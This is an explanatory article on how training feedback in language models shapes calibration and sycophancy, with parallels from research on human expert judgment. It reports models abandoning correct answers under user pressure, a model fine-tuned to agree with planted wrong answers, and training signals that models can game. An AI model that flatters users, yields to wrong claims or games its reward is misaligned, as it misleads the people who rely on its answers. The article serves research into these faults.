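# Which training feedback makes AI models calibrated rather than sycophantic

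## Calibration, sycophancy and the signals that train a model

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn much of their behaviour from scores. During training, the model writes an answer, a person or a program scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score may depend on whether a person liked the answer, whether it matched an answer key, or whether a predicted event happened. Researchers have linked the choice of score to two faults in trained models. One is poor calibration, which means that the confidence a model expresses does not match how often it is right. The other is sycophancy, which is roughly telling people what they want to hear.

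Developers give calibration little routine attention. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public reports on nine recent models and found dozens of capability and safety results but no calibration figures. They present this as an illustration and acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases.

### Measuring confidence

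A model is calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at other confidence levels. Calibration applies only to a set of answers. If a model answers ten questions with 90% confidence in each answer and gets six right, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.30. This difference is its calibration gap. Expected calibration error (ECE) handles answers of mixed confidence by grouping them into bins by confidence and averaging the size of the gap in each bin, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. The ten answers above all fall in one bin, so their ECE is also 0.30.

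The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence in each answer and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. In the example, each right answer adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, for a total of 3.30 over the ten answers and an average of 0.33. If the model had stated 60% confidence in the same ten answers, the gap between confidence and accuracy would be zero and the Brier score would fall to 0.24. Lower is better on both measures.

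A model that puts 60% on every answer still doesn't help its reader tell the six right answers from the four wrong ones. The ability to separate right answers from wrong ones by confidence is called discrimination. It is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance level is 0.5. The table adds two variants of the example in which the model splits its answers into a more confident group of five, with four right, and a less confident group of five, with two right.

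| Confidence on ten answers, six of them right | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% on the stronger five, 40% on the weaker five | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 100% on the stronger five, 60% on the weaker five | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.71 |

No single column is enough to judge a model. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, a model can push its ECE toward zero by giving its average accuracy as its confidence every time, as in the second row. AUROC depends only on how confidence ranks the answers, so it stays the same when every confidence rises by 20 points. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability. But it combines calibration with discrimination, so the second and fourth rows both score 0.24 for different reasons.

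A model can be reasonably accurate and still poorly calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 unpublished four-option questions to 15 commercial models and asked for a probability with each answer. Guessing at random and always stating 25% would earn a Brier score of 0.1875. Five models did worse than that, several of them with reasonable accuracy, and the worst scored 0.367. *ConfidenceBench* also emphasizes that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but the two models in that comparison both scored 0.103, so the difference is too small to rely on.

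A model has at least two kinds of confidence, though the discussion so far has assumed only one. It can state a probability in words, or a researcher can read off the probability that the model assigns to the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its answer, and the two can disagree. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four sets of questions. They kept each model's answers fixed and changed only the text placed before the answer when they read the token probabilities. Token confidence had an average AUROC of 0.57 after a bare question and 0.76 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Stated confidence was at 0.70 in both cases, so whether it looked better or worse than token confidence depended on the preceding text, which many studies do not report.

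There is some evidence that the confidence a model states differs from its internal information about its own accuracy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this information is well calibrated and lies along one direction in a model's activations, while stated confidence lies along another, nearly unrelated direction. If this holds generally, part of the miscalibration comes from how models express confidence, and feedback on what they state could correct that part without teaching them new facts. Users see only the text, so stated confidence is the kind that matters to them.

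### Measuring sycophancy

Sycophancy means endorsing a user's stated or implied view, or praising the user, when facts or sound judgment do not support it. The basic test measures how much a model's accuracy drops when a user adds a wrong opinion to a question, compared with asking the question plainly. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, ran this test on five assistants, with the user mildly suggesting a wrong answer and admitting to being unsure. Accuracy fell by up to 27%. They also tried telling the assistant, after it had answered, that the answer did not seem right. One early model, Claude 1.3, then wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

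Counting changed answers is a crude measure of sycophancy because it combines the influence of the user's claim with how strongly the model favored its original answer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measures the two separately. On a multiple-choice question, it calculates the model's initial lead, which is the log-probability of the model's own answer minus that of the option the user will name, and then how much the user's claim reduces that lead. If a claim reduces the lead by 2, a model with an initial lead of 1 will change its answer but a model with an initial lead of 3 will not, even though the claim influenced both equally. A model can therefore look less sycophantic only because training has increased its initial lead.

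A user's opinion is sometimes evidence. If a doctor doubts a model's dosage figure, the model has a reason to reconsider. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) controls for this by asking the model for a probability under three conditions: with no opinion in the prompt, with the opinion of an unnamed third party, and with the same opinion attributed to the user. If the model shifts further for the user than for the third party, the extra shift is hard to justify as learning from evidence. This control probably understates sycophancy because, as the authors say, mentioning only one outside opinion may hint at what the user thinks.

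*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) screens out prompts that contain new evidence, then measures how far the support in a model's reply moves with the user's expressed belief, both on a log-odds scale. A score of 20 means that the reply moves about a fifth as far as the user does. In August 2026, the leading models ranged from roughly zero (Claude Fable 5) to 28 (GLM-5.2) in ordinary conversation. When the user assigned a task that rested on a doubtful claim instead of discussing the claim, the range was 17 to 70 and Claude Fable 5 rose to 19, which suggests that a good result in one setting is weak evidence about another.

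A model with a low sycophancy score can still make the reverse error of withholding validation the user deserves. In *FIGS* (2026), a test of eight models in longer conversations, Grok 4.6 had the lowest rate of sycophantic failures (26.2%) but the highest rate of failures in conversations where the user deserved some validation (26.4%).

### Two faults that vary separately

Sycophancy and miscalibration are separate faults, and a model can have either without the other. Suppose users attach their own guess to every question and are right 60% of the time. A model that adopts every guess and states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated and completely sycophantic. A model that never flatters users or gives way to them, but answers everything with 95% confidence and is right 70% of the time, is badly overconfident without being sycophantic. A model can also have both faults, by adopting the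 user's guess at 95% confidence, or neither, by working out its own answer and stating 70% confidence when it is right 70% of the time. Calibration measures also can't detect sycophancy in responses that state no probability, such as praise for a weak poem.

Experiments partly support this. Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024), in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, asked four models to predict how conversations would end and included wrong suggestions from the user. Accuracy dropped by 21 to 45 percentage points, yet the Brier score of the models' confidence improved. But the researchers had rescaled the raw confidence using known outcomes, which corrects much of the miscalibration from outside the model. Some of the improvement may also be arithmetic, because a model that is wrong nearly every time is easier to predict than one that is wrong half the time.

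In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) rewarded a small open model, Qwen3-8B, for agreeing with planted wrong answers, with a bonus for confident wording. Expected calibration error (ECE) on 1,000 exam-style questions rose from 0.097 to 0.103, a change that chance could easily produce (p = 0.38), so the experiment did not show the collapse named in the title. It is not strong evidence that calibration is independent of sycophancy either, because the run was short and the model had corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts before training, so it may never have become very sycophantic.

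The two faults can occur together. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, found that the model Gemma 3 12B changed 13% of its answers when its first answer stayed visible and 33% when that answer was hidden, which suggests that it favoured what it had already written. The same model gave contradicting advice far more weight than probability theory warrants. Because the advice came from a fictitious second model rather than a user, this behaviour is closely related to sycophancy but may not be sycophancy itself. Sharma and colleagues did see assistants give way to users on answers the assistants had rated as highly confident.

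When a model confidently agrees with a user who is wrong, its reply is both sycophantic and overconfident. A calibration test will miss this if it contains only plain questions that don't include a user's opinion.

### How training produces a model

Training begins with next-word prediction, which produces a base model. From an enormous body of text, the model learns to assign a probability to each possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This stage doesn't use anyone's approval of the model's answers, but the text is full of people deferring to one another, which may influence the model. In every base model that Yao and colleagues tested, a wrong claim in the prompt shifted the answer, and a claim attributed to a professor shifted it more than one from an unreliable source. Dropping an answer after a bare objection was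 largely absent from the base models but appeared in all the versions that had been trained further. These were open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

Developers usually train the base model on written examples of good replies, then train it further using scores. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the established way to use people's judgments as the scores, and it has three steps.

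A labeller first compares two replies to the same prompt and marks the better one. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen reply need not be correct. It only has to be better than the other, and both may be wrong.

A second model, the reward model, then learns to predict these choices. It gives each reply a number r, its reward, and in the standard version, the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that people prefer reply A to reply B depends only on the difference:

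P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When two answers have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred by a labeller. An answer whose reward is one unit higher has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is two units higher has an 88% chance. Training finds the rewards that make the labellers' recorded choices most probable, so an answer's truth affects training only to the extent that it influenced those choices.

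In the last step an algorithm adjusts the language model to earn high rewards, with a limit on how far it may drift from where it started. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the objective as

average reward − (1/β) × KL(new model, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's answer probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets how hard the training pushes. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr) and rescales so that the total is 1. With β at 1, an answer with one more unit of reward than its rival becomes about 2.7 times as likely, relative to that rival, as it was before; with β at 2, about 7.4 times. The limit on drift is there because a reward model built from a finite set of comparisons can badly misjudge answers unlike any the labellers saw.

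Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer against a known solution or runs the model's code through tests. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. This is the usual method for training models to reason at length about mathematics and programming. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and that a model gets 0 for admitting ignorance, just as it would for a mistake. In practice, reasoning models still go through a lot of RLHF as well, as Lambert observes, which makes it hard to tell which signal caused which fault in a finished assistant.

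### Signals the learner can sway

RLHF trains on an approval signal, which records what a person, or a model of a person, likes. RLVR trains on an outcome signal, which depends on a fact such as a known answer, a test result or an event. This distinction is useful, but what matters for training is whether the signal is resistant. A signal is resistant if the model being trained can raise it only by doing the task better, not by influencing the scorer or exploiting a flaw.

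Training signals vary in how well they resist being gamed, and a signal's label doesn't guarantee that it will. An expert with an afternoon to check a short proof is hard to sway with flattery, but a software test that tries only three inputs will pass a program that has merely memorised three outputs. Shapira and colleagues reasonably class a checker that favours bad answers as a specification failure, since a correct one would separate good answers from bad. Training will still push the model toward whatever the faulty checker rewards.

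A training signal can also be hard to game on correctness while ignoring confidence. Flattery can't make a wrong sum match the answer key, but the 1-or-0 reward has no term for confidence, so a model can state 99% on every answer without losing any reward. For any training signal, whether it comes from a person, a program or the outcome of events, we therefore need to ask whether the model can raise it without being right, and to ask this separately for the answer and for the stated confidence.

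## What research on human expertise says about learning from feedback

Psychologists have long studied a similar problem in people. Doctors, traders and firefighters all get some kind of feedback on their judgments, but some become skilled while others only become confident. Researchers have identified several ways people can learn the wrong lesson from feedback, and most of these have a possible counterpart in language model training.

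### When experience produces skill

Kahneman and Klein expected to write about their disagreements in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), but were surprised to find that they agreed on most of the conditions under which intuition deserves trust. Klein had spent much of his career studying people such as fire commanders, who usually thought of one workable plan and carried it out without comparing it with others. Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments that exposed errors in intuitive judgment. Earlier, he had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and he still felt he understood each candidate even after results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value.

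In "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise", Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein adopt Herbert Simon's account of skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings to mind what the expert has learned from similar ones. This only works if the environment contains valid cues, which are observable signs with a stable link to what happens next. The person also needs enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Nurses in intensive care units for newborns have both. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Stock traders lack valid cues, because any public information that predicted a share's price would already have moved it. Firefighters lack practice with fires in skyscrapers that have unexpected structural damage, since few have ever faced one.

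A valid environment can still be uncertain. Kahneman and Klein consider poker and bridge highly valid because good play reliably improves a player's chances, even though it doesn't win every hand. A skilled poker player may be right to be only 60% confident of winning, so expertise doesn't always come with high confidence.

A feeling of confidence is also not evidence of expertise. Kahneman and Klein say that people tend to feel confident when their information is consistent, whatever its quality, so several weak and overlapping pieces of evidence can produce a very confident judgment. They recommend judging expertise instead by the environment and the person's history of learning it. But they note that weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically resist making judgments outside their field, and suggest that clear feedback and direct consequences for error help people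 see where their competence ends. This is an impression from Klein's work with such experts, not a measured result.

In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that competence depends on the task as well as on the expert. He found evidence of expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. He found poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Researchers had disagreed about how competent experts are partly because they studied different experts. Decision researchers had mostly studied fields concerned with human behaviour, such as clinical psychology, while cognitive scientists had mostly studied fields such as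 physics, where the subject matter does not change.

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. Professionals are skilled at some parts of their job and not at others, and neither they nor observers can easily tell which are which. An auditor may be good at checking accounts receivable and poor at spotting fraud. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler (2015) write that analysts can learn to estimate what a share is worth, largely from earnings and a few other cues, but can't reliably predict how its price will change. Whether the environment is valid therefore depends on which question the analyst is trying to answer.

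One weakness of this account is that researchers often judge how valid an environment is by how well experts perform in it, so they can blame any failure on the environment afterwards. Kahneman and Klein admit that when Philip Tetlock began his long study of political forecasts, nobody could be sure how it would turn out. The experts consistently failed to beat untrained newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein infer from this that long-term political events are unpredictable. Training signals are easier to test, because researchers can compare a signal directly with known answers before training a model on it.

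### Where people learn and where they use what they learned

In *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) compare the setting where a person learns something with the target setting, where the person uses it. An environment is kind if the information in the two settings matches, apart from random error, and wicked if it differs systematically. Their example is a personnel manager who learns how good a test is from the performance of past applicants and uses the test to choose new ones.

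| Case | How the two settings compare | The hiring example | What the manager may get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (kind) | They match exactly | Test scores predict performance perfectly | Nothing |
| B (kind) | They match apart from random error | Test scores predict performance imperfectly | Individual applicants, but not the overall pattern |
| C (wicked) | Learning covers only part of the target | The manager hires only people who score above 10, and never sees how the others would have done | Whether low scorers would have done well |
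| D (wicked) | Learning includes cases that no longer arise | The local university lowers its admission standards and high scorers stop applying, but the manager doesn't realise | How good the next hires will be |
| E (wicked) | They overlap only partly, for a systematic reason | People who score above 10 get special treatment, such as excellent mentors, which improves their performance | How much of their success the test predicted |
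| F (wicked) | They have nothing in common | The manager judges by physical appearance, which is unrelated to performance | Everything |

A kind learning environment can still be hard to learn from. Hogarth and colleagues point out that a very noisy version of case B can leave the manager with worse predictions than case C. The two cases need different remedies because their errors have different causes. In case B, the manager can average out the noise by hiring more people, but in case C, even a thousand more hires who all scored above 10 would teach the manager nothing about people who scored below it.

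People seldom correct for differences between the setting where they learn and the setting where they apply what they learned. Hogarth and Soyer (2016), in *Kind and Wicked Experience in Marketing Management*, attribute many errors to an unspoken assumption that the two settings match. Even people who know that some cases are missing may have no good way to infer what those cases would have shown. Changing the environment can work better. When Hogarth and Soyer let participants watch simulated results of a random process one after another, the participants gave quite accurate answers to probability problems that people usually get wrong.

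### Feedback that the learner causes

The best-known example of a wicked environment comes from the medical writer Lewis Thomas, and Hogarth used it when he introduced the term in 2001. In the early twentieth century, a physician in a New York hospital became known for recognising typhoid fever before other doctors could. He believed the tongue's appearance revealed the disease, so he went round the ward feeling patients' tongues. The patients he picked out did develop typhoid, because he was carrying the infection from one patient to the next on his unwashed hands.

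This is an anecdote rather than a documented case, but it shows that clear and true feedback can still teach the wrong lesson. The patients did have typhoid, but the physician could raise his score by making people ill, so the outcome signal he learned from was not resistant. A calibration test wouldn't have caught the problem. If he had announced each diagnosis with 100% confidence and every patient had fallen ill, his calibration and his Brier score would both have been perfect.

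Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, describe a waiter who believes he can tell which customers will tip well and gives them better service. Those customers then tip well, perhaps because of the service. He could test his judgment by serving some promising customers badly and some unpromising ones well, but if his judgment is good, the test will cost him tips. A learner who already gets good results has little reason to run such a test.

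Einhorn and Hogarth modeled this problem formally in 1978 and showed that people can learn to be overconfident in poor judgment, and stay that way, under a wide range of conditions. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 60% of applicants would do well in a job without help and 80% would do well with a mentor. A manager chooses by tossing a coin and gives every hire a mentor, so 80% of the hires do well. The manager sees a high success rate and never learns that 80% of the rejected applicants would also have done well with a mentor. If the manager had stated 80% confidence in each hire, that would have been well calibrated, even though the selection had no value.

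### Feedback that never arrives

The rejected applicants are an example of filtered feedback, in which the learner sees only a nonrandom subset of the outcomes. Survivorship bias is a familiar form of it. Investment companies close their worst funds, so the average past return of the remaining funds is higher than the average for all the funds. Failed businesses also disappear from view, which makes starting a business look safer than it is.

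Learners sometimes see an outcome but not its full size. A shop manager with unsold stock knows exactly how far the order exceeded demand, while one who sells out knows only that demand was at least as high as the order. Larrick and Feiler report that people in this second position come to underestimate demand, even when they are trained in the principles of stock management and rewarded for accuracy.

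Learners' own choices can also filter the feedback they get. Someone who has one bad experience with an option may avoid it and so never discover that the experience was unusual. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect. Overrating an option tends to correct itself, because the person tries it again and is disappointed. Researchers have used this asymmetry to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are, since those who distrust strangers avoid dealing with them.

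The effect doesn't require complete avoidance. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that it remains if a bad start only makes the learner try an option less often. In the simplest version, payoffs follow a normal distribution with a true average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The learner tries the option k times, then h more times if the average so far is positive or l more times if it is not. The learner's final estimate is the plain average of everything observed. Its expected value is

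−σ√k (h − l) / (√(2π) (k + l)(k + h))

Suppose learners make two tries, then ten more after a good start or only one more after a bad one. Their final estimates average 0.14 standard deviations below the true value, and about 59% of learners underestimate it. For example, if the true value is zero and the first two tries average +1, ten more tries bring the expected estimate down to 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, one more try brings it up only to −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally common, but bad starts affect the final estimate more because fewer tries follow them.

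The bias shrinks as samples grow, and it reverses if the learner samples more after a bad start. Better reasoning removes only part of it. Denrell shows that learners who update by Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to revise a belief, are right on average across all learners. Under standard assumptions, however, most of them end up too pessimistic.

### Whether experience is enough when outcomes are noisy

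Even complete feedback that the learner can't influence may be hard to learn from if chance plays a large part in it. The psychologist Berndt Brehmer reviewed experiments on this in 1980 and concluded that people "do not learn optimal strategies from experience", however much practice they get. He thought people lack a suitable way of thinking about chance, so they drop correct hypotheses after an unlucky result and return to wrong ones. He also pointed out that learning is harder outside the laboratory, where people may not know that there is anything to learn, what it is, or whether they have learned it.

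*Learning in a Probabilistic Environment* (Klayman, 1983) describes one of the more discouraging experiments, in which people saw three numbers, predicted a fourth and then saw the true value, which followed a fixed rule with 12% random variation. With the best possible rule, their predictions would have correlated 0.94 with the true values. After 200 rounds, the average participant had reached a correlation of 0.21.

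Klayman doubted that results like this apply widely. The rule in that experiment combined three sine curves, which few people would ever need to learn from experience. In a task with two cues and straight-line relationships, people reached a correlation above 0.70 out of a possible 0.80 after only 60 rounds. In Klayman's own study, 12 students played a computer game in which they predicted where a moving point would stop. Six features of the display affected where it stopped, and the students had to discover four of them themselves. They improved over about ten hours, mainly by finding new cues, and most were still improving at the end. But the game had no random element, so it doesn't show that people can learn well from noisy outcomes. The two-cue result is the better reply to Brehmer, and together with the sine-curve result it suggests that the form of the rule matters as much as the noise.

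### Four questions to ask of a training signal

These psychologists wrote about people, not language models, so applying their work to training is an argument by analogy. The analogy suggests four questions about any signal that scores a model's answers.

This research suggests four questions to ask about a training signal. The first is whether the signal tracks the truth, which is Kahneman and Klein's requirement of a valid environment, with truth as the thing to be predicted. The second is whether the learner's own actions can change the signal, as the typhoid physician's could. The third is what the signal leaves out, such as the applicants the manager rejected or the option the burned learner didn't try again. The fourth is whether the training setting matches the setting of use. Hogarth's cases C to F cover the ways the two can fail to match.

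The table gives provisional answers for three kinds of signal, based on how each signal works. Experiments may show that some of these dangers are small in practice.

| Question | A person's approval | A check against a known answer | The outcome of a predicted event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it track the truth? | Only as far as the person can recognise it | Yes, if the answer key or test is correct | Yes, but a single outcome is weak evidence about a probability |
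| Can the learner's own action change it? | Yes, through flattery or persuasion | Only by exploiting a flaw in the check | Only if the prediction affects the event |
| What does it leave out? | Mistakes the person doesn't notice | Questions with no known answer, and often the stated confidence | Events that have not yet happened |
| Does training match use? | Only if the raters resemble the users and want what the users need | Well for similar problems, less clearly for advice or opinions | Only if future events resemble past ones |

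Hogarth's cases help with the last row. Case C would be training a model only on questions with answer keys and then asking it for career advice, since the training leaves out part of the target. For case D, suppose a model learns to state 80% confidence on a mixture of easy and hard questions, and is right 80% of the time. If users look up the easy answers themselves and send it only the hard questions, it will be overconfident, even though its training data contained plenty of hard questions and every score was correct.

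The hot stove effect plausibly has a counterpart in model training too. If a model's admissions of doubt happened to score badly in the first few rounds, it would produce fewer of them, and training would have fewer chances to reward the ones that score well. Large batches of answers reduce this risk, as does the limit on how far the model may drift from its starting point.

### Testing the analogy

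Human approval gives a model a kind environment for learning what raters like, because the feedback is quick and plentiful and raters' tastes are regular enough to learn. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, the model should therefore become skilled at pleasing raters. The environment becomes wicked only if the target is truth, just as an analyst's environment changes when the question moves from what a share is worth to where its price will go. On this view, when approval causes sycophancy, the model has successfully learned to please raters rather than to be truthful.

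Likewise, a reward model's confidence may be perfectly calibrated for predicting which answer labellers will choose but not for predicting which answer is true.

Raters also learn from feedback, and they are expert at some tasks but not others. A chess master who rates chess explanations has had years of clear feedback, while someone who rates long-term political forecasts has probably had almost none, however confident they feel. Raters' approval should therefore be a much more reliable sign of the truth in some subjects than in others, even when the same people do the rating.

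A model also gets far more trials than a person. Participants in the sine-curve experiment had 200, while a training run can score more answers than anyone could get feedback on in a career. Brehmer's pessimism about noisy tasks may therefore apply only weakly to models. Statistical methods already handle weak cues better than people do. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, in which simple algorithms beat human judges in 63, did about equally well in 65 and lost in 8. They attribute the algorithms' advantage to finding weak cues and applying them consistently. But extra trials remove only random error. If raters systematically prefer pleasing falsehoods, more trials will teach the model that preference more precisely.

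Larrick and Feiler stress that people learn much of what they know from others. Medical students, for example, study the results of thousands of earlier cases before they treat anyone. Pretraining on text gives a model something similar, so it may already contain the right answer before it gets any feedback. Feedback may then change the model's outputs more than its underlying knowledge. Knowledge passed on this way can also be wrong, as when doctors kept bleeding patients for centuries.

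People in a wicked environment can sometimes overcome its misleading feedback by experimenting. The waiter could vary his service, and the physician could have washed his hands and seen whether his patients still fell ill. Standard training algorithms have no comparable step for testing whether the score is right, so developers have to test it themselves, for example by checking a sample of highly rated answers against facts the raters didn't have.

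## Which feedback calibrates people, and which makes them conform

Weather forecasters are the best-known example of very well-calibrated people, and researchers often credit their feedback, because they soon find out whether each forecast was right. Experiments only partly support this explanation, since learning the right answer each time often does little to improve calibration. In other experiments, people who had an audience to satisfy shifted toward the audience's opinion when they knew what it was.

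### Forecasters, bridge players and doctors

In *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, Plous plots confidence against accuracy for weather forecasters and doctors. The forecasters' curve, from data Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler published in 1984, lies almost exactly on the line where confidence equals accuracy. The curve for doctors judging whether patients had pneumonia lies mostly below that line, which means they were overconfident. The doctors' data come from *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 1981, reprinted 2009).

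The figures people usually quote for this contrast are second-hand. The Behavioral Scientist's *Who's more accurate*, quoting the book *Risk Intelligence*, reports that when forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained almost 90% of the time, but when doctors gave a 90% chance of pneumonia, only about 15% of patients had it. Overcoming Bias' *Overconfidence Erases Doc Advantage* reports that doctors were 88% confident on average and 20% of the patients were ill. These may be two readings of the same data. In both, the doctors' confidence was about 70 percentage points too high in the cases where they felt surest.

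Expert bridge players resemble the forecasters. In *Facing Uncertainty in the Game of Bridge*, Keren (1987) asked players to estimate the probability that one side would make its contract, which means winning at least as many tricks as it had promised. The experts were close to perfectly calibrated, while the amateurs were overconfident. Amateurs also learn the result of every hand within minutes, so quick, clear results can't be all that makes a bridge player well calibrated.

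Doctors get worse feedback than weather forecasters. Forecasters can see whether it rained, but doctors usually need a chest X-ray to confirm pneumonia. In *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment*, Christensen-Szalanski found that doctors ordered X-rays more often for patients they already thought likely to have the disease, so they learned less often whether the other patients had it. Clinic data suggest that this misled doctors about which symptoms to look for. They relied on signs associated with pneumonia among the patients they had X-rayed, although other signs predicted it better across all patients.

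Missing X-rays don't easily explain the overconfidence, though. The patients whom doctors rated at 90% were the ones most likely to get an X-ray, so the doctors had a good chance of discovering that most of them were healthy. Other differences between the groups may matter as much:

- Forecasters state probabilities every working day. Doctors mostly decide whether to test or treat, and gave numbers because researchers asked for them.
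- Overlooking pneumonia is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, so a high number may partly express caution.
- Rain is common and pneumonia is not. If one patient in 20 has pneumonia, a set of symptoms must be 171 times as common among the sick as among the healthy to justify 90% confidence. If it rains one day in three, the evidence for rain needs to be only 18 times as common before wet days as before dry ones.

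Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead found that the doctors responded sensibly to how much each symptom's presence or absence predicted, and appeared to account correctly for how common the disease was. The doctors may have ranked patients fairly well by their likelihood of having the disease but given them the wrong probabilities, which would be a failure of calibration more than of discrimination.

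Doctors can also be well calibrated. *Evaluating and Combining Physicians' Probabilities of Survival in an Intensive Care Unit* reports that four groups of physicians were reasonably well calibrated about which patients would survive. The groups differed mainly in discrimination, which is how well their estimates separated patients who survived from those who died. Intensive care staff almost always learn whether their patients survive, so this result fits the feedback explanation, but comparing professions can't separate the effect of feedback from the effects of other differences between them.

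### Telling people the answer, or telling them how confident they are

Experiments can vary only the feedback people receive. From outcome feedback, people learn what happened or which answer was correct. From performance feedback, they learn how good their judgments have been overall. Calibration feedback is a type of performance feedback that compares people's confidence with their accuracy. For example, "it rained on Tuesday" is outcome feedback, and "it rained on 60% of the days when you gave an 80% chance of rain" is calibration feedback.

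In principle, people could work out how well calibrated they are from the outcomes of enough individual forecasts. They would have to remember what they had said each time, group the forecasts by confidence and count how many in each group were right. They would also need a lot of forecasts. Suppose someone is right only 60% of the time when they say 80%. After ten such forecasts, there is still about a one in six chance that eight or more were right, which would give them no reason to lower their confidence. After a hundred, it is extremely unlikely that 80 or more were right.

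*The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992) compared outcome feedback with calibration feedback. People forecast 55 football games in each of four sessions and received feedback before the last three. Outcome feedback had very little effect. Calibration feedback improved calibration, in one step between the second and third sessions. A third group received feedback on discrimination, which is how well they separated likely winners from likely losers, and did little better than the outcome group. Feedback of this kind does not tell people what to look for.

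An earlier experiment found a similarly sudden improvement. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 general knowledge questions and discussed their calibration with them after each session. Most of the gain came from the first session. The training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others, so people had not acquired a general ability to judge their own certainty.

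Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, tested whether calibration and discrimination need different training. They showed 84 students slides of artworks and asked for the probability that each came from the later of two periods. One group then saw a graph of their own calibration and discussed it for a few minutes with an experimenter, who stressed avoiding extreme probabilities where appropriate. Another group heard a 30-minute lecture on art history. A control group did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged 100 new slides, half hard and half easy.

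| Before → after | Calibration feedback | Art history lecture | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, hard slides | 56% → 58% | 57% → 71% | 58% → 60% |
| Overconfidence, hard slides (points) | 19 → 11 | 18 → 18 | 19 → 17 |
| Overconfidence, easy slides (points) | 4 → −2 | 4 → 11 | 5 → 2 |
| Discrimination, hard slides (higher is better) | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.055 → 0.056 |

The lecture taught students a good deal about art but made them more overconfident on the easy slides, where their accuracy rose from 74% to 81% and their average confidence rose from about 78% to 92%. Stone and Opel think this was a reasonable mistake, since the students knew they had learned something but couldn't tell how much.

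Calibration feedback reduced overconfidence without improving discrimination. The reduction was modest, and compared with the control group it was significant only on the hard slides, and only just (p = 0.05). Most of it came from students no longer answering 0% or 100%, as the experimenter had advised. That advice works for overconfident people, but it left these students slightly underconfident on the easy slides. They may have learned to avoid extreme numbers more than to judge when they were likely to be right.

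Outcome feedback can calibrate people when it shows them how well they are doing overall. Stone and Opel describe an experiment in which people answered five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who learned the answers were slightly underconfident afterward, while those who did not stayed overconfident. In another experiment, outcome feedback on a vocabulary test made people more overconfident, presumably because they felt they were doing well.

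### Results that don't fit the simple account

Some experiments suggest that the kind of feedback hardly matters. In Önkal and Muradoğlu (1995), *Effects of feedback on probabilistic forecasts of stock prices*, 68 business students forecast 34 stocks on the Istanbul exchange for four weeks, assigning probabilities to six ranges of price change. One group saw only the closing prices, another also saw each stock's price change marked beside their own forecasts, and a third saw all of this plus calibration feedback and an overall score. Calibration improved in all three groups between the first week and the last.

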